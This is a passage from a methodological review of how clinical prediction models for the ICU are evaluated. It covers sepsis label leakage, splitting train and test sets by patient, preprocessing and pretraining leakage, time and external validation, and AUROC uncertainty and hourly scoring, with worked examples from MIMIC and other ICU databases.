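Lasko and colleagues describe a common mistake in which researchers cut the records of sepsis patients at onset but use the whole stay for everyone else. Only patients without sepsis then have events that happen near discharge, such as coming off the ventilator, so the model learns to predict no sepsis from these events. The length of the record also reveals the label.

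The direction of that second leak depends on the cohort. In Schamoni and colleagues' ICU, the median sepsis patient became septic after 5.8 days, while the median patient without sepsis stayed two days. If a study in that ICU used whole stays for the patients without sepsis, a record that reached day five would usually belong to a sepsis patient. Seymour and colleagues found that, across whole hospitals, doctors first suspected 86% of infections within 48 hours of admission. With the same design in that setting, a long record would point to a patient without sepsis. In both settings, a model could reach an AUROC well above 0.5 from the number of hours since admission alone.

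*Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* explicitly defines a substitute onset for the comparison patients, six hours before the midpoint of the hospital stay or hour 12, whichever is later. The prediction time is six hours before that onset, as it is for the sepsis patients. For a stay of ten days, the midpoint is hour 120, the substitute onset hour 114 and the prediction time hour 108. For a stay of 20 hours, the prediction time is hour 0, when the patient has just arrived.

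The midpoint rule keeps the window away from discharge, but the midpoint depends on the discharge date, which nobody knows in advance. The rule also doesn't match the timing of the two groups. If most sepsis begins in the first two days and predictions for the comparison patients are made on day four or five, a model can still tell the groups apart by hours since admission.

A simple improvement is matching, in which the researcher gives each comparison patient the onset hour of a randomly chosen sepsis patient, provided the comparison patient was still in the ICU at that hour. The hour is then only very weakly related to the label. But the resulting AUROC measures performance on a balanced comparison at selected hours, whereas a ward runs the model on every patient at all hours.

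If a model scores every patient at every hour, patients without sepsis don't need a substitute onset time. Each hour is labelled positive if sepsis begins within the chosen horizon, and hours after onset are excluded. In van de Water and colleagues' sepsis task, only about 1% of hours are positive. Time since admission is a legitimate input in this setup, because a model on the ward would also have it and sepsis is more common at some points in a stay than at others.

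## Splitting the data into training and test sets

Split leakage can inflate a study's AUROC even if its cohort, inputs and labels are sound. It happens when information about the test patients reaches the model or its preprocessing during development. The most obvious form is a patient whose records appear in both the training and test data. This can happen when the researcher randomly assigns hourly rows, ICU stays or hospital admissions to the two sets instead of assigning whole patients.

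### Ten stays, six patients

Suppose a small database holds ten ICU stays of six invented patients:

| Patient | Hospital admission | ICU stays | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | 1, 2 | no |
| A | second | 3 | yes |
| B | first | 4 | no |
| B | second | 5 | no |
| C | only one | 6, 7 | yes |
| D | only one | 8 | no |
| E | only one | 9 | no |
| F | only one | 10 | no |

A researcher sends about 30% of the data to the test set. The outcome of one such draw for each method might be:

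| Assigned at random | Test set | Patients on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly rows | three hours in ten from every stay | all six |
| ICU stays | stays 2, 5 and 7 | A, B and C |
| Hospital admissions | stays 3, 5 and 8 | A and B |
| Patients | stays 6, 7 and 10 | nobody |

If the data are split by row, the model may train on a patient's blood pressure at 14:00 and be tested on the same patient at 15:00, usually with the same label. A split by stay keeps the hours of each stay together, but it can put one stay in the training set and another from the same admission in the test set, and both have the same label for in-hospital death. A split by admission keeps those stays together, but a patient with several admissions can still appear in both sets. Only a split by patient keeps all of each patient's data in one set.

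Splitting by stay can put the same patient in both the training and test sets, unless the cohort has only one stay per patient. In HiRID, a person admitted twice has two patient numbers, so nobody can ensure that all of a person's stays go into the same set.

*Representation Before Training* (2026) splits MIMIC-IV by patient, and 75.1% of the 85,057 hospital admissions in its main test set come from patients with at least two admissions in that set. If the researchers had assigned admissions at random instead, with 80% for training, roughly 60% or more of the test admissions would have belonged to a patient who also had an admission in the training data. The share from returning patients is lower for ICU stays. MIMIC-IV has 94,458 ICU stays from 65,366 patients, so at most 62% of the stays can belong to patients with more than one.

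### How much patient overlap adds

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* uses the walking speeds of four people to show how splitting by record can inflate accuracy. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person has ten identical records. If the researcher splits the data by record, the same speeds appear in the training and test sets, so the model is right every time by matching records to people, without learning to detect the disease. If the researcher splits by person, the test speeds are not in the training data, and the model is right about half the time.

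Nobody seems to have published a comparison of splitting by ICU stay and splitting by patient for predicting death in MIMIC. The closest measurement uses chest X-rays from the hospital where MIMIC was collected. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies for Multimodal Chest X-Ray* (Bui, Tran and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a benchmark of 29,083 X-rays from 10,479 patients, in which models predict eight diagnoses. For models trained on eleven items from the patient record, such as age, heart rate and smoking, the average AUROC was 0.960 when the data were split by X-ray and 0.592 when they were split by patient.

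A difference of 0.37 is extreme, and it results from how the benchmark was built. Its makers had copied one set of labels and one set of eleven record values to all of a patient's X-rays, even those taken years apart, so the values effectively identified the patient. Bui and colleagues showed this by using a lookup table instead of a trained model. For each test X-ray, the table searches the training data for an X-ray with the same values and copies its label. It found a match for 78.4% of the test X-rays and did almost as well as the best models.

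They then repeated the experiment with labels taken from each X-ray's own admission. The AUROC was 0.719 with a split by X-ray and 0.579 with a split by patient. With a third set of labels, taken from the radiologist's report on each X-ray, the split hardly changed the AUROC. Patient overlap therefore seems to inflate a score mainly when the label stays the same across a patient's records, although the three sets of labels also cover different diagnoses.

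By this reasoning, the effect on ICU studies should depend on the task. Patient overlap should raise phenotyping scores a lot, because chronic diseases persist. It should raise scores most for hourly warnings when the data are split by row, because neighbouring hours are nearly identical. *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram* found significant inflation in a related setting, where each person had many short recordings and the researchers split the data by recording. Predicting death is different, because anyone with a second admission survived the first. If a model has memorised that patient A survived, it will tend to underestimate A's risk during the final stay. Overlap between admissions could therefore even lower the AUROC, whereas overlap within an admission, as with patient C, raises it.

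Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, tested whether training on a patient's earlier records changes a model's predictions for that patient's later ones. They trained 200 models, each on the earlier records of a random half of the patients. For every later record, they compared the predictions of models that had trained on that patient's earlier records with those of models that had not. On the emergency department data in MIMIC-IV, the predictions differed significantly for 2.25% of later records with a random forest, 0.12% with a neural network and 0.04% with logistic regression.

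Across the datasets, which also included X-rays and electrocardiograms, models trained on patients' earlier records did better when those patients' health had not changed, but more often missed new conditions. Testing on patients who also appear in the training set therefore makes a model look best on the cases where a warning matters least.

Patient overlap between the training and test sets also distorts comparisons between models, because some types memorise more than others. The X-ray benchmark measured performance with F2, which runs from 0 to 1 and puts more weight on finding cases than on avoiding false alarms. When the data were split by X-ray, the best tree-based model scored 0.793 and logistic regression scored 0.313. When they were split by patient, logistic regression came first with 0.297 and the tree ensembles scored about 0.28. A large network's lead in a study that splits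 by row could therefore come from memorisation.

A hospital's future patients will include people from its training data, which is one argument for splitting by record. But a hospital can instead use what it knows about returning patients by giving the model their history as an input. Under a split by patient, Bui and colleagues raised a model's AUROC from 0.579 to 0.741 by adding the patient's age and previous diagnoses. Researchers can also report results for returning patients separately.

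One line of code can check for patient overlap by finding patient numbers that occur in both the training and test sets. A reader without the code can look for the word "patient" in the description of the split. "We randomly divided the ICU stays" is a warning sign unless the cohort has only one stay per patient.

### Leaks in the preparation and the choice of model

A study can split by patient and still leak if any step that learns from data runs before the split.

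| Step | What reaches the model | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling or filling gaps with averages from all patients | averages that include test patients | compare with a run that uses training averages only |
| Selecting inputs by their link to the outcome in all patients | test patients' outcomes | shuffle the outcomes, rerun everything, and see whether the AUROC stays near 0.5 |
| Copying records of the rarer outcome before the split | copies of test patients | search for identical or nearly identical rows on both sides |
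| Choosing the model or its settings by test score | a preference for whatever suits these test patients | ask how many versions the researchers tried and on which data |
| Reusing one public test set for years | other teams' published test results | test on patients nobody has used before |

Leakage from scaling and imputation (filling in missing values) is probably the least harmful kind in large cohorts, because the average heart rate of 30,000 patients is almost the same as that of 24,000 of them. The risk is greater if the software fills a gap with values from the most similar patients, since some of them may be in the test set. The problem is easy to avoid. Van de Water and colleagues fill a gap with the patient's last known value or, if there is none, the average of the training data. *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) likewise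 calculates all scaling and imputation values from the training patients in MIMIC-IV and eICU.

Selecting inputs is more dangerous because it uses the outcomes. Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 words from clinical notes for a link with death, and none is truly linked. About 500 will still pass a 5% significance test by chance. If the researcher tested them on all patients, those chance links will also be in the test set, and the model will appear to predict death. The check in the table works only if the researcher shuffles the outcomes before selecting the inputs.

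If researchers copy records before the split, copies of the same record can land in both the training and test data. If 10% of patients die and the deaths are copied until both groups are the same size, each death appears nine times. With five-fold cross-validation, the chance that all nine copies land in the same fold is 0.2 to the eighth power, or about three in a million, so nearly every death in the test fold has an exact copy in the training data. Sheikhalishahi and colleagues' eICU study may have this leak, unless the team copied records separately within the training and test data.

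Copying records to balance the two groups isn't worth the risk of leakage. Bui and colleagues compared several balancing methods, applying each to the training data only. When no patient appeared in both the training and test sets, none of the methods raised the average F2 by more than 0.01 compared with no balancing, and balancing made the predicted risks less accurate.

Choosing a model by its test score tends to inflate that score, because the choice favors models that were lucky on the test set. Suppose twenty models have the same true AUROC and chance moves each measured score by a standard deviation of 0.003, about what Sheikhalishahi and colleagues' confidence interval implies. If the errors are independent, the best of the twenty will score about 0.006 too high on average, which is half of the 0.012 by which that study's recurrent network beat a plain one. The actual inflation is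 smaller because all twenty models are tested on the same patients, so their errors are not fully independent.

Nested cross-validation keeps test patients from influencing the model settings, because the researcher chooses the settings on part of the training data and uses each test fold only once. It takes a lot of computing, so researchers sometimes take shortcuts. Van de Water and colleagues tuned their models on the first two or three folds and then used the same settings for all five. Some test patients in the other folds were in the training data of the first folds, so their data influenced the settings. With a few dozen trials per model and tens of thousands of stays, the effect is probably tiny.

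The same thing can happen gradually across a field. Many teams have tested models on the mortality task of Harutyunyan and colleagues, which has a fixed list of test patients. A team that drops an idea because it scored poorly on this task, or adopts one because it scored well for others, is using the test set to make choices, even if it never looks at the test patients during its own training. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* calls this implicit reuse of test data the most important problem with splits by person. It recommends isolating the test data from the start or running a preregistered replication. A new MIMIC release with additional patients could also provide fresh test data, provided that researchers test only on the added patients.

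### What automatic checks catch

Korkmaz (2026), in *bioLeak*, presents a package for the statistics language R that is meant to prevent several of these mistakes. The user states whether the data should be split by person, laboratory batch, study or time. The package then builds the folds, repeats the preprocessing within each training fold, and can tune settings in nested folds. A separate audit looks for trouble in the finished model by testing four things:

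- whether the predictions still beat chance when it shuffles the outcomes
- whether the folds line up with batches or studies
- whether one input, or several together, predict the outcome suspiciously well
- whether nearly identical records exist

The audit has limits. The quick version of the shuffling test can't distinguish leakage from real skill. In simulations with a real signal and no leakage, it gave a positive result in 84% of runs. The scan of single inputs can also miss leakage, because it gives a warning only at a score of 0.9. When Korkmaz added a noisy copy of the outcome as an input to data from 2,015 ovarian cancer patients, the copy scored only 0.54, though the scan of all inputs together detected a problem. The audit examines one finished pipeline, so it can't show how many models the researchers discarded earlier or whose records were used to pretrain a model.

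In Korkmaz's simulations, the condition labelled "subject overlap" raised the AUROC by an average of 0.089. But Korkmaz produced it by adding each person's average outcome as an input, while keeping each person's data in a single fold, so the increase is weak evidence of how much a careless split inflates the AUROC. The cancer data are better evidence. With the same inputs and model, the AUROC was 0.682 when one study was held out at a time and 0.717 when every fold mixed patients from all studies.

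### Splitting by time

A hospital trains a model on past patients and uses it on future ones. A researcher can imitate this by training on earlier years and testing on later ones. A random split by patient puts patients from the same years in both sets, so the model learns care practices that a model in use could not have been trained on yet.

The recorded dates in MIMIC can't be used to split patients chronologically, because each patient's dates are shifted by a separate random amount. A patient recorded in 2130 may have entered the hospital after one recorded in 2170. *Foundation models for electronic health records* (2025) assigned MIMIC patients to training, validation and test sets by the "randomized time" of their first hospital admission. This puts each patient in only one set, but the split is random, so it doesn't test the model on patients admitted after those it was trained on.

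MIMIC-IV gives each patient a reference year in shifted time and the three-year group of real years that it corresponds to, so ICU stays can be put in approximate chronological order. If the reference year is 2153 and the group is 2011 to 2013, a stay in 2155 took place two years later, between 2013 and 2015. Because the real year is uncertain by up to two years, a researcher who wants a clean separation should leave out some years between the training and test data.

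MIMIC-III does not group stays by year, but the hospital switched its ICU record system from CareVue to MetaVision in 2008. The two systems use different item codes (heart rate is 211 in CareVue and 220045 in MetaVision), so researchers can tell which system recorded a stay. This allows one split by time, into stays before and after the change.

Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, obtained special permission to see the real years in MIMIC-III. They predicted death in the ICU from the first 24 hours of 21,877 stays. For each test year from 2003 to 2012, they trained on all earlier years. One version used 181 raw item codes as inputs, and the other combined codes with the same meaning into 68 groups.

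| Model | Average AUROC, raw codes | Average AUROC, grouped codes | Largest fall, raw codes | Largest fall, grouped codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The models trained on raw codes performed much worse in 2008, when the codes they had learned disappeared from the data. With a random split, the random forest scored 0.82 on raw codes and 0.86 on grouped codes. The random split overstated the score by about 0.05 with raw codes and by less than 0.02 with grouped codes. Patient overlap can't explain either difference, since the cohort contained only first ICU stays.

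These results are now mostly of historical interest because they describe one hospital's change of software, and many current pipelines, such as the one by van de Water and colleagues, routinely combine equivalent codes. The study still shows that a random split can hide a problem that would suddenly make a model unusable.

Later work on MIMIC-IV found no such collapse. Bui and colleagues used the year groups to train on patients from about 2010 to 2015 and test on patients from about 2015 to 2018. With labels from each X-ray's own admission, their record-based model reached an AUROC of 0.598, compared with 0.579 under a random split by patient. Adding image data raised these to 0.663 and 0.650. The AUROCs were low even under the random split, so they had little room to fall, and no one seems to have used the year groups to run the same test for ICU mortality.

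A time split also needs a rule for patients who appear in both periods. Bui and colleagues assigned each patient by the date of the first X-ray, so 30.5% of the training X-rays were taken during the test period. A stricter design would drop those later records from the training data. Another option is to keep returning patients in the test set and report their results separately, because removing them would exclude many chronically ill patients.

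### Testing on another database

External validation, which tests a finished model on another hospital's data, rules out patient overlap as long as the two databases share no patients. Van de Water and colleagues trained a GRU on each of four databases to predict ICU death, then tested each model on all four. The scores on the diagonal are for models tested on the database they were trained on.

| Trained on | Tested on Amsterdam | Tested on HiRID | Tested on eICU | Tested on MIMIC-IV |
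|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0.839 | 0.796 | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| HiRID | 0.805 | 0.848 | 0.773 | 0.805 |
| eICU | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.860 | 0.860 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.816 | 0.785 | 0.817 | 0.876 |
| The three others together | 0.825 | 0.796 | 0.824 | 0.839 |

The AUROC of the model trained on MIMIC-IV fell from 0.876 on MIMIC-IV to 0.817 on eICU and 0.785 on HiRID. A model trained on HiRID itself reaches only 0.848 there, so 0.028 of the 0.091 fall on HiRID reflects patients who are harder for any of these models to rank. The remaining 0.063 comes from moving the model to a different database. The full fall therefore doesn't measure how much the MIMIC-IV score was inflated. On eICU, the same calculation gives 0.016 for the patients and 0.043 for the move.

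Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, recommend training a local model on the external database for comparison whenever that database is large enough. Without this comparison, a model can seem to improve when tested on new data. Their sepsis model trained on eICU had an AUROC of 0.749 on eICU and 0.769 on MIMIC-IV, but this was well below the 0.824 reached by a model trained on MIMIC-IV. The largest fall in AUROC they saw was 0.21, for a kidney injury model trained on the Amsterdam database and tested on eICU.

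A model may perform worse at a new hospital for many reasons, and leakage is only one of them. Lasko and colleagues list overfitting, leaks, differently defined variables and use of the model for the wrong question as mistakes that researchers can avoid. Other causes are differences between the hospitals themselves, such as in the causes of disease and in habits of testing and recording. They cite CheXNet, a model that reads chest X-rays. Its developers first split the data by image and later corrected this to a split by patient, but the corrected model still did badly at other hospitals.

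A good external score doesn't prove that a study is free of leakage either. Split leakage can't help a model with patients it has never seen, but input leakage can raise external scores too. A model that reads the final billing codes, for example, would probably do well at any hospital that records them in the same way. To measure split leakage, a researcher should therefore use the original database and compare the score on test patients who also appear in the training data with the score on those who don't.

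### What a pretrained model has already read

Many recent models are pretrained on a large body of records, images or text to learn general patterns before they are trained on a particular task. If the pretraining data included the test patients, splitting the data correctly afterwards doesn't prevent leakage. The network may already have been trained on records of a patient's later admissions, including the death it is supposed to predict.

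For models pretrained on hospital records, the solution is to split the patients before pretraining. *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model* (2023) describes splitting all patients once, with 70% for training and 15% each for validation and testing, and drawing the patients for every later task from these groups. Placidi, Stibbe and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining*, also split by patient before pretraining. They fitted the tokenizer, which turns records into the units the network reads, on the training patients only.

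Leakage is harder to check for in models pretrained by someone else. A network pretrained on MIMIC-III may have been trained on some of the MIMIC-IV test patients, because the two databases overlap. Placidi and colleagues describe MIMIC-IV 3.1 as version 2.2 with additional patients, so a model pretrained on one version and tested on the other also needs a test set that excludes its training patients.

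Bui and colleagues compared two networks for reading X-rays. One, RAD-DINO, had been pretrained on 96.6% of the images in their study. Only 228 of the 10,479 patients had no image in its training list, too few for a separate test. The other network had been trained on Stanford X-rays and on none of the study's images. With labels from each X-ray's own admission, RAD-DINO reached an AUROC of 0.637 and the Stanford network 0.592. The networks also differ in design, training method and training data, so it is impossible to tell from this comparison how much of the 0.045 difference comes from RAD-DINO's pretraining on the study's images.

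RAD-DINO's pretraining used no labels, so the model could not have memorised the diagnoses, but it may still have learned to represent these particular images unusually well. This matters for the study's conclusions because adding images to the patient's earlier diagnoses significantly improved the AUROC with RAD-DINO but not with the Stanford network.

Language models pose the same problem, and their developers rarely publish a full list of the training text. The data use agreement for MIMIC limits who may receive the records, but small demonstration versions of MIMIC-III and eICU are open to anyone. Training text collected from the web could include these versions, as well as notes that researchers quoted in papers or left in public code. Knolle and colleagues expect memorization of individual patients to affect language models too, but they tested only models that classify records, images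 and electrocardiograms, so they did not measure how much such text adds to a language model's score on MIMIC.

Researchers can reduce doubt about contamination by also testing the language model on notes from a hospital that has never shared its data. A much lower score than on MIMIC may be due to contamination or to differences between hospitals, which affect every external test.

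## Calculating the AUROC and its uncertainty

Even with a well-chosen cohort, legitimate inputs and a clean split, a model is tested on a limited number of patients. Another sample from the same hospital would give a slightly different AUROC, and the difference is often larger than the improvement reported for a new model.

### How far chance moves an AUROC

A formula that James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published in 1982 estimates the standard error of an AUROC, which is the typical distance between the measured value and the one that an unlimited number of similar patients would give. For an AUROC of $A$ measured on $n_1$ patients who died and $n_0$ who survived,

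$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}},\qquad Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\qquad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

$Q_1$ approximates the probability that two random patients who died both score higher than the same random survivor, and $Q_2$ the probability that one random patient who died scores higher than two random survivors. The formula includes both terms because pairs that share a patient are not independent. If a patient who died has a low score, for example, most of that patient's pairs are in the wrong order.

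For a test set with 300 deaths, 2,700 survivors and an AUROC of 0.86, $Q_1$ is 0.754, $Q_2$ is 0.795 and the standard error is 0.0138. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 0.83 to 0.89. In the eICU study by Sheikhalishahi and colleagues, the recurrent network had an AUROC 0.012 higher than a plain network, which is less than half the distance from the middle of this interval to its edge.

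Adding survivors hardly reduces the standard error, which falls only to 0.0136 with 27,000 survivors instead of 2,700. With 1,200 deaths and the original 2,700 survivors, it falls to 0.0072. The number of deaths therefore matters far more than the size of the test set, but many papers give only the size. Bakumenko and colleagues tested their model on 2,448 stays, or about 320 deaths at the 13.2% mortality of the benchmark they used, so the example above is close to a real study.

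### Comparing two models on the same patients

Researchers who have the individual scores usually bootstrap instead of using the formula. They draw patients at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, until the sample is as large as the test set. They calculate the AUROC of this sample, repeat this thousands of times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

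Each bootstrap draw should take a whole patient, with all of that patient's stays and hours. Drawing hours instead can make the interval up to about seven times too narrow (the square root of 50) if each patient contributes 50 nearly identical hours. Drawing stays causes a milder version of the same error. *ICare-DT* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents a transformer that updates its forecasts for ICU patients every hour. Its validation results are based on draws of patients, but its test results are based on draws of stays, although the 30,099 test stays came from 20,886 patients.

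A comparison of two models needs an interval for the difference between them. Two models tested on the same patients tend to make the same mistakes, because some patients who die look well to any model. Their AUROCs therefore rise and fall together from sample to sample, and the difference varies less than either score. If the correlation between the two AUROCs is $r$, then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{difference}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2+\text{SE}_2^2-2r\,\text{SE}_1\text{SE}_2}$$

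For a gain of 0.012 on the 3,000 patients of the example, with a standard error of 0.0138 for each model, the result depends almost entirely on the correlation:

| Correlation | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (two separate groups of patients) | 0.020 | −0.026 to 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.014 | −0.015 to 0.039 |
| 0.9 | 0.006 | 0.000 to 0.024 |
| 0.95 | 0.004 | 0.003 to 0.021 |

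Overlapping confidence intervals for two models' AUROCs don't show that the models are equally good. The published AUROCs aren't enough to test for a difference, because calculating the correlation between them requires both models' scores.

The paired bootstrap estimates a confidence interval for the difference between two AUROCs by resampling patients, without a formula. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) drew the same patients for both sides of each comparison, calculated the difference in AUROC, and used the standard deviation of 1,000 such differences as the standard error. Harutyunyan and colleagues resampled the test set of their MIMIC-III benchmark 10,000 times and called a difference significant if one model beat the other in more than 95% of the samples. This rule is lenient, since the usual two-sided test corresponds to about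 97.5%. Even so, most of the differences between their mortality models were not significant, and three of the six LSTM variants did not significantly beat logistic regression. They attribute this to the small test set.

The required test set grows quickly as the gain shrinks. If the correlation is 0.9 and there are nine survivors for every death, a study needs about 620 deaths in the test set to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.012. For a gain of 0.0035, it needs about 7,300. *DT-ICU* (Guo, 2026) reports 7,364 deaths across all 94,458 ICU stays in MIMIC-IV, so almost the whole database would have to be test data.

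Li and colleagues added their network's summary of the patient to a gradient boosting model and compared it with gradient boosting alone. The gain of 0.0035 for acute kidney injury in MIMIC-IV was statistically significant, but the gain of 0.0010 for low blood pressure was not. Such similar models have highly correlated scores, which probably explains why a difference as small as 0.0035 was detectable. A significance test can't show whether that difference would matter to a patient.

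### What "plus or minus" refers to

Papers often print an AUROC as 0.86 ± 0.01 without saying what varied. The figure may come from any of these procedures:

| Spread over | What the researchers change | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random seeds | starting weights and order of the training data | Would training the model again give the same score on these patients? |
| Folds | training patients and test patients | How much does the score vary between parts of this database? |
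| Repeated cross-validation | the way the same patients fall into folds | How much does the average depend on the split? |
| Bootstrapped patients | test patients only | How much would the score vary with other patients like these? |

None of them shows how the model would do at another hospital.

In an example from Li and colleagues, the spread across seeds and the spread from the choice of patients happen to be about equal. They trained five models that differed only in the seed and predicted death within 48 hours for 11,498 stays. The average AUROC was 0.798, with a 95% interval across seeds of 0.768 to 0.828. About 2.6% of the patients died, or roughly 300, so the Hanley-McNeil formula also gives an interval of about ±0.03 for the choice of patients. A reader who mistook the published interval for one over patients would have the right width by luck, but would still miss about half of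 the total variance. An interval for the average over seeds also shrinks as researchers train more models, even without adding patients.

More often, the published spread is too small. van de Water and colleagues ran five-fold cross-validation five times and reported the standard deviation of the five averages. Their transformer had an AUROC of 0.841 ± 0.002 for predicting death in the Amsterdam database. The database has 23,106 stays and 15.8% of the cohort died, so there were at most about 3,650 deaths, and the standard error from sampling patients is at least 0.004. The published figure is smaller because all five repetitions used the same patients. van de Water and colleagues also bold every model within one standard deviation of the best, so the choice of standard deviation affects which models look tied.

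In five-fold cross-validation, the standard deviation of the AUROC across folds partly reflects chance in which patients are tested, because each fold tests different people. But each fold tests only a fifth of the data, so the standard deviation is larger than the uncertainty of the average AUROC. Dividing it by the square root of five gives a rough standard error, which is somewhat too small because the five models share most of their training patients.

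### One score per hour

Tasks with hourly predictions add another choice, because a patient has many scores and the AUROC needs a rule for combining them. Suppose a model scores four patients every hour until they develop sepsis or leave, and every scored hour of P and Q falls within six hours before onset:

| Patient | Sepsis | Hourly scores |
|---|---|---|
| P | yes | 0.6, 0.8 |
| Q | yes | 0.3, 0.5 |
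| R | no | 0.1, 0.2 |
| S | no | 0.4 for fifteen hours, 0.9 for one hour |

Pooled scoring treats every hour as a separate case. The four positive hours and 18 negative hours make 72 pairs, of which the model orders 53 correctly, so the AUROC is 0.74. Patient S accounts for 16 of the 18 negative hours and largely determines the result. Weighting the hours so that each patient counts equally raises the AUROC to 0.85. Keeping only each patient's highest score instead gives an AUROC of 0.50, because S's single score of 0.9 is higher than any score from either sepsis patient.

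An alarm threshold of 0.55 would catch P, miss Q and raise one false alarm for S. Counted by hour, two of the three alarms are correct. If consecutive alarms for the same patient count as one, one of the two alarms is correct.

A longer stay gives a patient more chances of a high score, so the effect of keeping only each patient's highest score depends on which patients stay longer. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 hospitalizations in three Boston-area hospitals. The median stay was 4.7 hours for patients without sepsis and 6.8 days for those with it.

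Tuttle and colleagues calculated an AUROC of 0.86 when they used each patient's maximum prediction, but 0.62 when they scored the predictions hour by hour and averaged the results. At the threshold that Epic recommended for a first evaluation, the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. When they muted the model for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They think early false alerts silenced the model shortly before sepsis began.

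That comparison was biased toward the maximum, which was taken over the eight hours before onset for sepsis patients and over the whole stay, usually a short one, for everyone else. The hourly method is also stricter than pooling. It compares patients at the same hour after admission, so the AUROC doesn't benefit from the fact that 72% of the sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours. A pooled AUROC would benefit from this and would probably lie between the two figures. An evaluation in four other hospital systems found a much smaller gap, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 per hospitalization and 0.75 to 0.85 per prediction.

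The Berlin team found the opposite effect on MIMIC-IV, where patients without sepsis had longer records (a median of 1.7 days, against 0.8). It tested one network, trained to predict sepsis six hours ahead, in three ways, each with and without giving the comparison patients the onset hour of a random sepsis patient. This matching changed the AUROC on MIMIC-IV as follows:

| Scoring | Effect of matching |
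|---|---|
| Every hour, with each patient weighted equally | −0.06 |
| One prediction, six hours before onset | −0.14 |
| Highest score per patient | +0.04 |

Without matching, the comparison patients' stable hours before discharge raise the AUROC of the first two methods, while their longer records lower the AUROC of the third. The team considers unmatched hourly scoring closest to use on a ward, where the software runs until the patient leaves and nobody knows the onset in advance.

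Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 91 studies of sepsis models in *A methodological systematic review of validation and performance*. The median AUROC was 0.886 for predictions six hours before onset and 0.783 for complete stays in outside data. The two medians come from different sets of studies, so the gap does not measure how much any one model's AUROC would fall.

Alarm-based measures describe the work a model creates. *SepsisLens* (2026) reports the share of sepsis stays with at least one alert before onset, the share of hours with an alert among patients without sepsis, and the median time from first alert to onset. An alert at any earlier hour counts as a success, so a model that raised an alert for almost everyone on arrival would catch nearly every case with a long lead time, and only the false alarm rate would reveal the problem. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for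 ICU Monitoring* (2026) prevents this for treatments such as ventilation by merging nearby alerts into episodes and matching each episode to at most one event. For deterioration, however, it accepts alerts up to two hours after the event, and those late alerts detect the event rather than warn of it.

In Berlin, a threshold that detected 80% of sepsis onsets produced 0.55 alarms per hour for each patient without sepsis, or 11 an hour in a unit with 20 such patients. Silencing each patient's alarms for four hours after the first reduced this to about three an hour. In MIMIC-IV, silencing reduced the rate for 20 such patients from five alarms an hour to just over one.

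### AUROC against AUPRC

Many authors prefer the AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, when the outcome is rare. Recall is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, and precision is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome. The argument for the AUPRC, according to *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), is that the AUROC can stay high despite many false alarms, because these can be a small share of the many patients without the outcome.

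*Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.786 for an outcome with a prevalence of 2.8%. At the chosen threshold, the model raises no alarm for 97.7% of the negatives, yet three out of four alarms are false. *VAE-Inf* (2026), citing a 2015 paper by Saito and Rehmsmeier, adds that a large improvement in finding rare cases may barely change the AUROC. Consistent with this, the leaked inputs that Bao and colleagues tested raised the AUPRC about five times as much as the AUROC.

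McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the conclusion. They write both metrics in the same form:

$$\text{AUROC}=1-\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\text{FPR}(t)\right]$$

$$\text{AUPRC}=1-P(y=0)\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(f(x)>t)}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the score of a random patient with the outcome, FPR($t$) is the share of patients without the outcome who score above $t$, $P(y=0)$ is the share of all patients who don't have the outcome, and $P(f(x)>t)$ is the share of all patients who score above $t$. In a given test set, $P(y=0)$ is the same for every model, so the two formulas treat models differently only because of the denominator, $P(f(x)>t)$. The AUROC gives all false positives the same weight, while the AUPRC gives more weight to those near the top of the ranking, where few patients score higher.

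Take ten patients, two of whom died, ranked second and seventh by risk. The AUROC is 10/16, or 0.63. The AUPRC, calculated as the average precision at the two deaths, is (1/2 + 2/7)/2, or 0.39. Now correct one mistake by swapping a death with the survivor ranked just above it:

| Ranks of the two deaths | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 7 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| 1 and 7 (mistake at the top corrected) | 0.69 | 0.64 |
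| 2 and 6 (mistake in the middle corrected) | 0.69 | 0.42 |

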